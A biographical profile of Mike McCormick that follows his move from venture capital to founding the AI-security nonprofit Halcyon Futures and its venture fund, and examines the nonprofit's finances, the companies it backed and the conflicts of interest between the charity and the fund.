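# Mike McCormick, Founder of Halcyon Futures: Career and Public Views

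## From Georgetown to venture capital, and the decision to leave (to 2022)

Mike McCormick is a former venture capitalist in San Francisco and the founder and chief executive of Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that recruits experienced founders and executives to work on the safety and security of artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2022 he invested for GreatPoint Ventures, a firm that mostly backed companies in health care, insurance and business software. Much of the public record of those years is short biographies in staff and investor directories. The fullest account is his own, in *Mike McCormick*, a 102-minute interview on The Delphi Podcast from October 2025.

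A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares. Limited partners supply the money but do not manage the fund. General partners run it and decide what to buy. At a larger firm, a partner who likes a company must also persuade an investment committee, a group of colleagues who approve or reject each deal. Young companies usually raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round and moving on to larger ones called Series A, Series B and so on. An investor who leads a round often receives a seat on the company's board or sends an observer, who attends meetings without a vote.

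AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. On The Delphi Podcast, McCormick described deliberate misuse, such as a government using AI to watch all its citizens or an amateur using it to help make a pandemic virus. He also described loss of control, in which people build a system far more capable than themselves and cannot contain it. AI security, the term he prefers, covers protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks made with AI.

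### Georgetown, startups and Rubicon

McCormick went to college in Washington, D.C., thinking he might work in policy, but found startups more fun. According to his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, he started two businesses with classmates at Georgetown University and earned a BA there, with courses in politics, economics, history and philosophy. The investor directory NFX lists the degree as government and history, and adds a certificate in entrepreneurship from Stellenbosch University in South Africa.

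The names of the two student businesses are uncertain. NFX's *Mike McCormick* lists him as a co-founder of Life's Last Needs, which may be one of them. Other sources confirm some of the jobs on that page, but some entries look like a computer's wrong guesses, including an internship and a grant at a University of Washington physics laboratory.

After Georgetown, McCormick moved to San Francisco and worked on a couple of startups around 2011 and 2012. One was probably LiquidSpace, where NFX lists him as working in business development and operations. He told The Delphi Podcast that he then got "startup ADD" and founded a venture firm so he could work on a dozen or more companies at once. He said he ran its fund for two or three years.

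He did not name the firm in the interview, but it was Rubicon Venture Capital. Zonebourse's *Mike McCormick*, an entry on a French financial site, lists him as founder and principal there from March 2014 to February 2016, though it dates Rubicon to 2013, before he arrived. A principal at a venture firm finds and works on deals but ranks below the partners.

Founders Space names another founder of Rubicon, Andrew Romans, an entrepreneur and author of books on venture capital. It lists him as co-founder and general partner and does not mention McCormick. The Org lists McCormick as a co-founder, which fits Romans's role better than the interview's "I founded a VC firm". McCormick said he ran the fund, but he probably shared that work with Romans, since Romans was a general partner. Romans has an MBA from Georgetown and once managed a network of investors called Georgetown Angels, so the two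 may have met through the university, although neither man's biography explains how they met.

Rubicon invested in internet, software and connected-hardware companies from late seed rounds to Series B, according to Romans's own Vator profile, *Andrew Romans*. Its limited partners included wealthy individuals, family offices, corporations and institutions. They could also put extra money into particular companies through "sidecar" funds that invested alongside the main fund.

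### Comet Labs

In 2016 McCormick became a principal at Comet Labs, a venture firm that invested in AI and robotics. It was his first job as an AI investor. In his account on The Delphi Podcast, he leaves out this job, which came between his own small firm and a much bigger one.

Comet Labs began in 2015 as a subsidiary of Legend Star, a large Chinese fund for early-stage companies, according to its own description on Private Equity List. It had offices and laboratory space in San Francisco and Beijing. In April 2016, its press release *Early-Stage VC Becomes Most Aggressive Investor in Robotics and Machine Learning Space* (2016) announced ten investments made within six months. Seven of the companies were still secret. The other three were PRENAV, whose drones steered by computer vision and inspected structures such as cell towers and wind turbines; Transcend Robotics, which built ground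 robots that could climb stairs; and DotDashPay, which let machines take card payments. The firm already held shares in the drone maker Matternet, the radar company Oculii and the Chinese facial recognition company Megvii, among others.

This was AI for business customers, and Flyover Labs' *E74* (2016), an interview with one of McCormick's colleagues, described it the same way. According to Private Equity List, the firm's thesis was that AI and robotics would let people rebuild industries one at a time. These accounts don't connect McCormick with any particular investment, and Comet Labs had bought its Megvii shares no later than his first months there.

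McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that "big crazy ideas" about AI and other subjects had occupied him since about 2016 or 2017, when his job involved meeting AI startups. He credited science fiction and people writing online, and did not mention the job. It seems likely that the job contributed something, but he has not said so.

### GreatPoint Ventures

In 2017 McCormick joined GreatPoint Ventures (GPV). Zonebourse lists him at Comet Labs until the end of that year, probably because the site rounds dates to whole years. GPV invested between $250,000 and $20 million in seed, Series A and Series B rounds, according to The Network's *Mike Mccormick*, a LinkedIn-style career history. The firm made fewer than ten new investments a year.

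McCormick said on The Delphi Podcast that he was attracted by the access. His senior colleagues had run large technology companies or been partners at Kleiner Perkins, one of the best-known venture firms, and they could take a private jet to see the chief executive of Walmart. F4 Fund, a directory of investors, lists Ray Lane, a former president of Oracle, as a partner emeritus at GPV.

Sources differ on GPV's size. MATS's *Mike McCormick*, a biography on the site of a training program for AI safety researchers, puts the firm at more than $1 billion under management, as does The Network. McCormick himself said "a couple billion dollars now" in 2025. RIA Intelligence's *GREATPOINT INVESTMENT MANAGEMENT, LLC* lists 13 funds whose gross asset values add up to about $1.6 billion, which fits the biographies and means McCormick rounded up generously. NFX gives a much smaller figure, $291.6 million,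 but InforCapital shows that this is the size of GPV's second fund alone.

His rank is also less clear than his biographies suggest. The Network lists him as a partner from 2017 to 2022. But when GPV led a funding round for the insurance startup Spot in July 2021, Insurance Edge's *Spot Raises $15m, Rolls Out Point Of Sale Product* (2021) and Life Insurance International both called him a principal. GPV may have promoted him in the following months, or he may use "partner" loosely for the whole period. On the podcast he said both that he was a partner until 2022 and that, had he stayed, he "would have been a partner".

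The Spot deal is the best-documented example of his work there. Spot sold accidental injury insurance from $25 a month, through partner organizations, to people with or without ordinary health insurance. It raised $17.5 million, including $2.5 million in debt. McCormick joined its board and called the product "a fundamental fix" for American health insurance. He left the board in May 2022, according to Zonebourse, the same year he left GPV.

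In November 2021 (MergerLinks, 2021), GPV led a larger deal, a $40 million Series B for Sirona Medical, whose software brings the separate programs radiologists use, including AI tools, onto one platform. McCormick's entry on The Network lists him as the investor who led the round and as a board observer. Sirona Medical's announcement does not name him, but quotes Andrew Perlman, GPV's founding managing partner, who took the board seat. Both accounts can be true, since a junior investor often does the work on a deal while a senior one approves it and joins the board, but no independent source confirms McCormick's role.

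His other investments at GPV included the Series B of Atlas Health, which helps patients find financial aid for their medical bills, and the seed round of Endear Health, which helps older people use their healthcare benefits. MATS credits him with early investments in several "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion) but does not name them.

In 2018, while at GPV, he joined Founders Pledge, whose members promise a share of their earnings to charities chosen for how much good they do. The size of his commitment is not public. His profile on The Org links his support for such organizations to climate change, mental health, technological breakthroughs and catastrophic risks. The list does not mention AI by name, but his professional biography already included an interest in problems on this scale before Halcyon existed.

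### The decision of 2022

McCormick said on The Delphi Podcast that in 2022 he had to choose between committing to GPV long enough to become one of its senior managing partners and working on something else. His reasons for leaving concerned both his beliefs about AI and what he could do about it from inside a venture firm.

He had come to think that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence within his lifetime. He follows OpenAI in defining AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work; superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. He thought either would be by far the largest event in human history. He felt that most of Silicon Valley was thinking about smaller things, such as better accounting software, personalized education or improvements in radiology. He did not dismiss these uses, and GPV had backed a radiology company, Sirona,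 a few months earlier. But it bothered him that few investors were asking what AI would do to society as a whole.

McCormick said that people have a strong "status quo bias", an expectation that the future will look roughly like the present, and that COVID also showed him how fast that expectation can prove wrong. This argument makes radical change easier to imagine but does not establish whether or when AI will bring it, and he bases his case for that on other grounds.

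He drew a second, gloomier lesson from the pandemic. About a year into it, while still at GPV, he took a walk with a friend who makes very large grants for biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. McCormick assumed that governments would now be stockpiling supplies and investing heavily in prevention. The friend told him he was naive, because people were sick of the subject and it had become partisan. McCormick did not give this conversation as a reason for leaving, but it would have given someone in his position reason to doubt that the world prepares for disasters without being pressed to.

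One practical reason McCormick left was that unusual proposals were hard to get past GPV's investment committee. The firm did invest in AI, and he said it still does, but a few of his proposals "maybe hit a bit of a wall". He estimated that winning over a company's chief executive took 20% of the effort of a deal, and winning over his own committee took the other 80%. Asked whether frustration had driven him out, he said nobody was holding him down. He would have been the most junior partner, with the least experience and credibility, and he wanted to build something he could shape himself.

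His other objection was to venture capital itself, because a venture investor can only buy shares in companies. Someone tackling a global problem, he argued, would also want to influence policy, pay for research, support nonprofits and inform the public, and much of that work will never earn a return. This objection best explains what he did next, because a more adventurous venture firm would have solved his problems with the committee and his junior rank, but would not have let him fund a research charity.

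McCormick gave this account three years after the event, as the head of an organization that asks other successful people to make the same move. He also said he took a large pay cut, which is some evidence of conviction, although he gave no figures. He kept some ties with GPV. According to The Network, he became a venture partner there in 2022, a title firms commonly give to part-time or outside associates.

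In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Emergent Ventures announced a grant to McCormick. The program, run by the economist Tyler Cowen, funds individuals with promising projects. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures, 23rd cohort* (2022) describes him in a single line, as a grantee from "San Francisco and venture capital" who would "see if the Emergent Ventures model can be scaled". The line confirms that he had turned from investing to philanthropy by the end of that year. It does not mention AI, and the project it describes is a way of giving money to talented people in any field. McCormick says that after leaving GPV he made grants in AI safety, AI security and biosecurity, and that this work led him to start Halcyon.

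## Founding Halcyon Futures and how the nonprofit works (2022–2025)

Sources give either 2022 or 2023 as the year Mike McCormick founded Halcyon Futures. The Network lists him as founder and chief executive from 2022, and Fundable's database entry on the organization gives the same year. But in his summary on Founder Lodge, a startup funding site, McCormick wrote "In 2023 I founded Halcyon," and in October 2025 he told The Delphi Podcast that it had started two years earlier.

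Tax filings suggest that Halcyon opened in 2023. Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of the nonprofit's filings, begins that year, when Halcyon took in about $3.6 million and spent only $141,458, which is consistent with opening partway through the year. The earlier date of 2022 probably refers to grants McCormick made before Halcyon existed, since MATS also says he began making grants that year.

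The Network lists a grant McCormick received in 2023–2024 to explore "new models of entrepreneurial philanthropy" but doesn't name the funder. It was probably Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen's program. Marginal Revolution had announced an Emergent Ventures award to McCormick in December 2022 for a very similar purpose, and NFX's *Investing Profile* lists him as a grantee. If Emergent Ventures was the funder, it helped pay for the period in which he worked out what Halcyon would be.

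Halcyon's own donors are harder to identify. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that they give knowing they will get no return, but he did not name any. Grantable puts Halcyon's revenue at about $5.7 million for 2023 and 2024 combined but does not name the sources.

### The missing peers

McCormick's case for a new organization starts with who was already working on AI safety. On The Delphi Podcast, he said that most of the field had come out of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalists of Berkeley, California. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, while the rationalists write and argue about reasoning and the future of AI. He has friends in both communities and said he did not mean this as a dig.

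But he thought these communities put off newcomers such as a 40-year-old who has built and run a big company, becomes worried about AI, and goes to an AI safety conference. Everyone there is about 23 and "a little quirky". The visitor meets nobody who seems like a peer, does not know what to make of it, and drifts away. McCormick had felt something similar when deciding whether to leave GPV, and said he built what he had been looking for.

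He gave no figures on how many senior people came and left, so this is one well-placed person's impression. Some funding for career changes already existed. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records almost $7.5 million in grants between 2022 and 2025 to people pursuing careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended the grants after inviting applications. But a busy chief executive may never fill in such an application, and would not meet anyone just by receiving a grant. This fits McCormick's view that companionship was scarcer than money.

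McCormick's larger premise is that talent comes first. He said starting Halcyon was "much more about talent than money". He argued that solving any big problem takes money and staff, and that excellent entrepreneurs and leaders are good at raising money and recruiting. An organization that brings in one such leader should therefore get the money and staff it needs.

Recruiting leaders from outside the field is attractive because a small nonprofit cannot hire hundreds of researchers but might persuade a few people who can. To test the approach, someone would have to compare organizations run by Halcyon's recruits with similar ones run by people already in the field, judging their research or effect on policy as well as their fundraising. It would also matter whether the new leaders brought in new donors and staff or competed for existing ones. McCormick has offered success stories, which show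 that the approach can work but not how often it does.

The premise also leaves out the knowledge that leaders need from others. Even a good recruiter has to know which technical problems matter and whom to hire for them. Halcyon's own retreats bring entrepreneurs together with AI researchers, which suggests that in practice the field's existing expertise also comes first in some respects.

### What Halcyon does for a recruit

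Halcyon looks for people who have founded large companies, managed big teams, or held senior positions in government or universities. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes projects the two men might supervise, some of which suggest how Halcyon wants to find more such people. These projects include better recruiting systems and "social listening", which usually means following public posts to see who has become interested in a subject.

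Halcyon's early work with recruits is mostly conversation. Recruits may be worried about AI but unsure whether to start a company, start a nonprofit or take time to think. Halcyon advises them and does not insist that they start a new organization. According to the mission statement reproduced by Grantable, it also helps leaders take senior roles at existing organizations.

Halcyon then brings people together at retreats and smaller gatherings. At one retreat, McCormick and about 20 leaders from AI and AI security drew a grid on the floor and stood where their opinions placed them. One axis was whether AI development should go faster or slower, and the other was whether a few organizations or many should control it. McCormick said his own position on the grid changes. He looks for projects worth having wherever a person stands, and said Halcyon tries to back that kind.

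Introductions continue outside the retreats. A founder thinking of leaving a company might meet someone who has sold a company to Google, or have dinner with a billionaire who now gives money to the field. McCormick explained the value of these meetings using the French thinker René Girard's idea that people want what they see others wanting. Few successful people will be "the first weirdo to jump in the pool", he said, but they may follow someone they respect.

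Halcyon provides money when it would change a decision. A career transition grant lets someone leave a job before there is an organization to join. If the person then settles on a project, Halcyon can make a founding grant, help find a co-founder or introduce investors. Since 2025, McCormick has also been able to invest through his venture fund, Halcyon Ventures.

Most of the people McCormick works with receive no grant. Many are already rich, he said, or can change jobs quickly enough that the money would make little difference. They come for the network and a sense of belonging. This fits his account of the gap, but it makes Halcyon's work hard to measure from outside, since introductions don't appear in tax filings.

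### Goodfire

McCormick's most detailed example on The Delphi Podcast was Eric Ho, a founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch. Ho had become concerned about AGI two or three years before the interview but was still running his company. McCormick asked whether he would quit if Halcyon gave him a transition grant, gave another to his head of AI, and helped them both find a direction. Ho said yes, spoke to his board and left the company.

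Halcyon then held a retreat where the two men met leading AI researchers and other entrepreneurs. There they came across mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns a question into an answer. They later started Goodfire, a company that works on it.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of simple units called neurons. Engineers can look up every number, but the numbers are hard to interpret, partly because a single neuron is often involved in many unrelated ideas. Interpretability researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to one idea.

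In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions and even described itself as the bridge.

McCormick hopes people can do the same for dangerous behavior, such as giving instructions for a bioweapon. He compared it to brain surgery. He also sees a commercial use, because a hospital whose model diagnoses a patient with cancer would like to know why, and whether the reason is a good one. The bridge experiment shows that this kind of control is possible for a simple idea. It is much harder to be sure of finding every pattern behind a harmful plan, especially one the researchers did not think to look for.

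Halcyon invested in Goodfire's seed round before Halcyon Ventures existed. Anthropic and the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed then joined Goodfire's much larger Series A, a $50 million round announced in April 2025. The Network separates the fund's investments from "previous investments" but doesn't say which category Goodfire belongs to.

This is good evidence that Halcyon can matter, because McCormick described the decision as still open when he made the offer. But Ho was already worried and had raised money from large investors, so he might well have left RippleMatch a year later without the offer. The retreat may have made the bigger difference, since Ho and his colleague found the field they would work in there. McCormick is the source for both the offer and its effect.

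### The AI Underwriting Company

Rune Kvist also received a career transition grant while he was deciding what to do next and experimenting with insurance. He then founded the AI Underwriting Company. Halcyon, the investor Nat Friedman and the venture firm Emergence invested in it.

The AI Underwriting Company's customers, as McCormick described them, are fairly mature startups that sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A large corporation may want to buy an agent but worry about what could go wrong. A chatbot might misstate the corporation's refund policy and provoke a lawsuit, or an agent with access to internal files might leak them. The startup can now sell its agent with an insurance policy, so the buyer takes on less risk. The AI Underwriting Company works with large established insurers to provide the cover.

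The insurance is meant to improve safety. An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to test a startup's agent and estimate how often the agent will fail before selling a policy. It can require the startup to meet a standard, or charge less for better safeguards. The insurer can then use claims to see which safeguards worked and adjust its standard and prices. The startup has a commercial reason to cooperate, since a safer product becomes cheaper to insure and easier to sell.

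McCormick used seat belts as a historical example, saying that carmakers left them out for a long time and that the insurance industry got them put in because it was paying for so many deaths. This is only partly right. Some American carmakers were selling belts as an option by the mid-1950s, and a few states began to require them in the early 1960s. A federal standard put them in every new American car starting in 1968, two years after Congress passed a national vehicle safety law.

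Insurers did push for safer cars. They paid for research, and in 1983 State Farm won a Supreme Court challenge to the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic belts. But State Farm was seeking regulation, whereas McCormick describes a market that produces safety through premiums. Fire insurance is a better precedent for his view. In the 1890s American fire insurers paid for the testing of electrical equipment, work that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on household appliances.

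Insurance works best for accidents that happen often enough to count and cost little enough to pay for, such as a misquoted refund policy. An engineered pandemic is much harder to insure because insurers would have no useful record of past claims and the damage could exceed their assets. Kvist's company may make ordinary AI products more reliable, and its standards could encourage habits that help with larger dangers. It is much less clear that premiums could restrain a developer whose system threatened a whole society.

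### Transluce and the nonprofit's accounts

In 2024 McCormick joined the board of Transluce, according to The Network. Transluce is an independent research lab that builds tools for understanding and steering AI systems, which overlaps with Goodfire's work. It makes its tools open source and planned to use them on open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that outsiders could check the results. McCormick has said he does not mind whether the people he helps start companies or nonprofits, and he supported both a company, Goodfire, and a nonprofit, Transluce.

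NFX lists McCormick as Transluce's first funder and a board member. Grantable lists three grants from Halcyon in 2024, none to an organization named Transluce: $100,000 to the Center for New Data in Atlanta, $65,000 to Clarity AI Research in Sacramento and $20,000 to Manifold for Charity in San Francisco. Clarity AI Research sounds like it could be an AI lab's legal name, but Grantable does not connect it with Transluce. McCormick could also have funded Transluce himself or through another organization.

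The three grants came to $185,000, about 11% of the $1.7 million Halcyon spent that year. McCormick received $283,181 as chief executive and Shelby Summerfield $153,662 as head of operations. The remaining amount, nearly $1.1 million, could include retreats, other staff, and transition grants to individuals, which wouldn't appear on Grantable's list because it shows only organizations. This split is consistent with a nonprofit that mainly offers advice and introductions rather than grants.

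McCormick's pay was somewhat high for a nonprofit of Halcyon's size. Lucido Data, a site that compares nonprofit salaries, puts Halcyon's highest total compensation at 18% of its expenses, against a median of 15% for organizations of its type. A partner at a large venture firm can earn more than McCormick did and also share in the profits, so his pay is compatible with the large pay cut he says he took.

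Besides the two full-time staff, the filing lists Max Henderson as secretary and Kellie Liket as a director, each working one hour a week with no pay reported. Halcyon ended 2024 with $3.3 million in assets, roughly two years of spending at that year's rate. Its assets fell by about $92,000 even though its revenue exceeded its expenses by about $410,000, and Grantable does not explain the difference.

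By 2025 Halcyon was also supporting research programs run by others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names it among the backers of the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control and in line with what people intend. The project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI does not say how much Halcyon contributed. Given the nonprofit's assets a few months earlier, its share was probably small, unless a donor gave it money for the project.

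### Sixteen organizations and a quarter of a billion dollars

In October 2025 McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organizations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. He did not list them or explain how much Halcyon had to help an organization to count as having started it. On Founder Lodge he described Halcyon's role more modestly, saying it had "helped founders launch" more than 20 organizations, which had raised over $300 million in "follow-on funding", meaning money raised after the initial support.

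The $250 million is far more than Halcyon's own spending, which was about $1.8 million across 2023 and 2024, but the ratio between them does not measure Halcyon's return. Halcyon chooses people who have already built companies and raised money, and such people tend to raise money again. When the podcast's host asked why they did not go to a big venture firm, McCormick said that some do.

A few large rounds can also make up much of a total like this. Goodfire's $50 million Series A alone would be a fifth of it. Every early backer of Goodfire can truthfully say it helped the company raise that money, and if each counted the full amount, their combined claims would be several times what Goodfire received.

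Halcyon's effect is the difference between what these founders did and what they would have done without it. Someone like Ho might otherwise have left his job a year or two later, or chosen a business other than interpretability. The effect could be very large if he would have stayed at RippleMatch, and close to nothing if he was about to leave anyway. Halcyon could roughly estimate its effect by asking recruits about their plans when it first meets them, then following both those it helps and those it turns away.

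## The venture fund and his present role (2025–2026)

In 2025 McCormick returned to venture capital while staying at the nonprofit. The Network dates his fund, Halcyon Ventures, to that year, and in October he told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had added it "only recently". He expected nonprofits to do much of the work he cares about, especially research, policy and public communication. But he also thought big companies would solve a large part of the problem, and wanted to back them. A transition grant could help someone like Eric Ho leave a job, but it could not pay for a growing company's staff and computers.

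### A nonprofit first, then a fund

The podcast's host remarked that most people start with the fund, make a lot of money and then set up a nonprofit. McCormick said Halcyon had "flipped it". He compared the nonprofit to a platform team, the staff at a large venture firm who help its companies find employees, customers and advice. A new AI security fund would want to know AI labs, researchers, lawmakers and the security chiefs of companies that might buy its portfolio companies' products, and the nonprofit had spent two years getting to know them.

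There is no fixed route from the nonprofit to the fund. McCormick had known Ho and some others for more than a year before investing, and he wants to be the first investor in any company that comes out of the nonprofit's work. But only "about a third, maybe a quarter" of the fund's investments by October 2025 had begun with Halcyon's career support. The rest were in companies raising their first or second round. He could not ask those founders to spend a year getting to know him, because by then they would be raising a Series A.

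McCormick is the fund's solo general partner, so he no longer has to persuade an investment committee, the part of the job he disliked at GPV. He called himself "sort of a benevolent dictator" and admitted that this puts a lot on him. When he is unsure about a deal, he consults an advisory board. He said its members include leaders of alignment research at Anthropic and cybersecurity at Google DeepMind, founders of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

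These advisers know far more about AI than a typical investment committee, but they can only try to talk him out of a deal, whereas his colleagues at GPV could block one. Some also work for labs with their own interests in the companies he might ask about. Anthropic, for example, has invested in Goodfire.

The fund's commercial case is that companies will not deploy AI widely until they trust it. An AI agent that does an employee's job needs an employee's access to internal files, code and customers, which gives attackers more ways in. McCormick expects every Fortune 500 company to become a customer of the businesses he backs. He almost never uses the phrase "AI safety" with other investors, because many of them associate it with tinfoil hats. When he instead asks large venture firms whether they would like insurance for AI products or tools that make models easier to steer, they say yes.

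Interest from Menlo and Lightspeed supports his view that safety can be a business, but it also makes the fund less necessary. If they will pay for interpretability, a small fund matters mainly when it invests before they would or helps a founder they would not have met. Treating safety as a business also favors problems that customers will pay to solve. Because safety products remove a reason not to deploy AI, the fund should do well when deployment speeds up, whether or not the world is ready for it.

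The Network lists six investments, some of which may predate the fund: Goodfire; Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which attack AI models to find their weaknesses; Lucid Computing, which works on verifying where AI chips are; Softmax, which does alignment research; and Musubi, which helps online platforms moderate content and catch fraud. Fundable also lists Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, but its entry is weak evidence because it describes Halcyon Futures as a venture firm in Santa Monica.

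McCormick told The Delphi Podcast about another company, which had not yet made its name public. It plans to build data centers that draw gigawatts of power and can keep out the intelligence services of countries such as China and North Korea. Those services would want a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

### How he chooses founders

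When McCormick hears a good idea, he assumes that 25 other people have had it too, so he asks why this founder is the one to carry it out. Investors call this founder-market fit. Someone who wants to sell software for evaluating AI models is more convincing if they have already built a developer tools company and sold it to Google. For the secure data centers, he contrasted a 25-year-old former Google product manager with someone who had spent 20 years protecting American infrastructure for the intelligence services. The founders he backed roughly fit the second description.

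He also wants founders who regard the work as a calling, which is harder to check because good founders work out what an investor hopes to hear. McCormick said he hesitates to describe his thesis in public for that reason. So he looks for sacrifices, such as giving up an easy path to money and prestige, because people who only want to sound committed are less likely to have made them.

Halcyon's grants weaken this test. A founder who left a job with the help of a transition grant gave up less than one who left without it, although McCormick has usually known the grantee for longer. By 2025, investors were also competing for AI companies, so leaving a good job to start one was not obviously a sacrifice.

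He judges founders partly by instinct, which he admitted sounds unscientific and "maybe even unfair". He is put off by constant name-dropping and by founders who are always selling and never explore an idea with him. One founder told him every week for about six weeks that the round would close the following week. He recognized that first-time founders may behave badly out of insecurity, and he advised them to find mentors. But a solo investor who relies on instinct has no colleague with a vote to catch his mistakes, and founders who resemble people he already trusts will probably win him over more easily.

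His most unusual criterion is how a company is governed. A founder may start with a mission and then come under pressure to grow as fast as possible or return money to a Series C investor. McCormick likes founders who appoint independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences, or who form a public benefit corporation.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups incorporate, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who turn down a profit for the sake of the mission, but it does less to restrain directors who abandon the mission, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a private company, those suing must together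 own at least 2% of the shares, which an early investor may well hold. The form therefore works best when some shareholders care about the mission, and McCormick offers founders that kind of shareholder.

In October 2025 he said Halcyon had just finished a study of governance mechanisms that help founders stay on mission as their companies grow, and would release it soon.

### Charitable money and private profit

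The same structure raises a question about Halcyon's governance, because McCormick runs both the charity and the venture fund and could gain personally from a company that charitable money helped to create. Donors pay for the retreats, advice and grants that help a person leave a job and find an idea. If that person starts a company, Halcyon Ventures can buy shares early, when they are cheap. If the investment succeeds, the fund's limited partners make money and, on the usual terms, its general partner keeps about a fifth of the profits.

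US tax law allows a charity to help businesses, but any private benefit must be incidental to its charitable purpose, and insiders may not take more from it than their services are worth. An arrangement can follow these rules and still distort decisions. McCormick might favor recruits who are likely to start companies over those who would do policy work. A founder who has lived on a Halcyon grant might find it awkward to turn down Halcyon's fund or bargain hard over the price.

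The podcast's host did not ask about this concern, but some of McCormick's remarks are relevant to it. He said the nonprofit had also started many nonprofits, and that he didn't "really care" whether a recruit founded a company as long as the project was ambitious and made the world more secure. He said the fund's limited partners hope for a return but all share its mission. He compared the fund to a Halloween costume from an obscure television show, which means nothing to 49 out of 50 people but delights the other one. He also said he owned no stock in any of the AI labs.

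The nonprofits are the stronger part of this defense, since an organization that existed only to supply a fund with deals would have no reason to start them. The investors' motives matter less, because investors who share the mission are less likely to push a company to abandon it but still receive the profits. The donors' consent is also incomplete, because those who gave in 2023 and 2024 expected no return but gave before there was a fund that could benefit.

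At least two-thirds of the fund's investments did not begin with career support, which limits the problem but does not remove it. By McCormick's own account, the whole fund benefits from the nonprofit's relationships, including when it invests in a company whose founder never received a grant.

To reduce the conflict, the fund could give the nonprofit part of its profits or pay for the services it uses, and directors with no stake in the fund could approve grants to people it might later back. McCormick mentioned no such rules when he explained the structure on the podcast. Larger American charities must state on their annual return whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy and must report certain dealings with insiders, so Halcyon's return for 2025 should give a first indication of how it handles the conflict.

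There is still a reasonable case for keeping the nonprofit and the fund together. An ordinary venture fund would struggle to justify paying someone to spend months deciding what to do, especially if that person might decide to start a charity. A nonprofit alone would have to ask donors for money that investors would be willing to provide. The arrangement makes most sense if the nonprofit would make the same grants without the fund. Outsiders could judge that more easily if Halcyon published which of its grantees the fund had backed.

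### The team and the MATS fellows

Halcyon remains small, and McCormick said in October 2025 that it was "me and two others". MATS's *Ross Matican* lists one colleague, Ross Matican, as "Investor & Grantmaker", which suggests that the staff, too, work on both grants and investments. Matican began as a technology reporter at The Information and later worked at the venture firm Bessemer. At Halcyon he handles investments and incubations in cyber defense, biosecurity, and the verification and control of advanced AI.

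Matican and McCormick mentor a group of fellows at MATS, the training program for AI safety researchers. Most MATS mentors supervise research, but these two expect fellows to build products and organizations. Fellows choose their own direction and may arrive with rough ideas. MATS lists three main areas for projects. AI safety and alignment projects could cover interpretability, human oversight of AI, or whether AI systems might be conscious. Biosecurity projects could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, looking for new viruses in sewage and other samples, or cleaning indoor air with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. Cybersecurity projects could include protecting model weights or using public information to monitor large computing clusters.

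A second kind of fellow would work on Halcyon's own network. The mentors want people with at least five years' experience in areas such as recruiting or business operations. Their priority is sorting through the thousands of people in Halcyon's contact database and matching them with its portfolio companies and other urgent needs. This would apply McCormick's talent-first theory on a larger scale than dinners and retreats allow. It also raises the conflict described above, because a fellow at a charitable training program could recruit staff for companies partly owned by a private fund.

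### The Alignment Project and Asymmetric Security

Halcyon's part in the Alignment Project is closer to conventional philanthropy, because the project supports research that few venture funds would pay for. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 grants. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, raised the total funding to £27 million. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to a group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control.

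The project also has a commercial side. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it offers researchers grants, computing credits from Amazon and investment from private funders. Halcyon could supply grants or investment. The announcement does not specify which, and it names Halcyon's nonprofit, not its fund. The institute at first planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

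The fund's best-documented recent investment is in Asymmetric Security, which announced a $4.2 million pre-seed round in January 2026. Susa Ventures led the round, and Halcyon Ventures and Overlook Ventures joined, according to Arghire's *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding*. Founder Lodge lists the same $4.2 million on its page for Halcyon Futures, but it labels Halcyon an investor, so the figure is the size of Asymmetric's round, not money that Halcyon raised. The amount Halcyon invested is not public. The fund has no connection with the anti-ransomware company called Halcyon.

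Asymmetric, founded in 2025 with offices in London and San Francisco, investigates computer break-ins. Its software collects evidence from a customer's email, login and cloud systems, works out what the attacker did and recommends a response. Human investigators handle unusual cases. The company also turns real attacks into tests and training environments for AI models, and Founder Lodge's *Asymmetric Security* lists leading AI labs among those whose defensive abilities the company wants to improve.

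This is close to the kind of business McCormick says he wants, one that speeds up defense as attacks get faster. But a model trained to reconstruct attacks might also learn something about carrying them out. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on who can use the trained models and how quickly they can act on what the models find.

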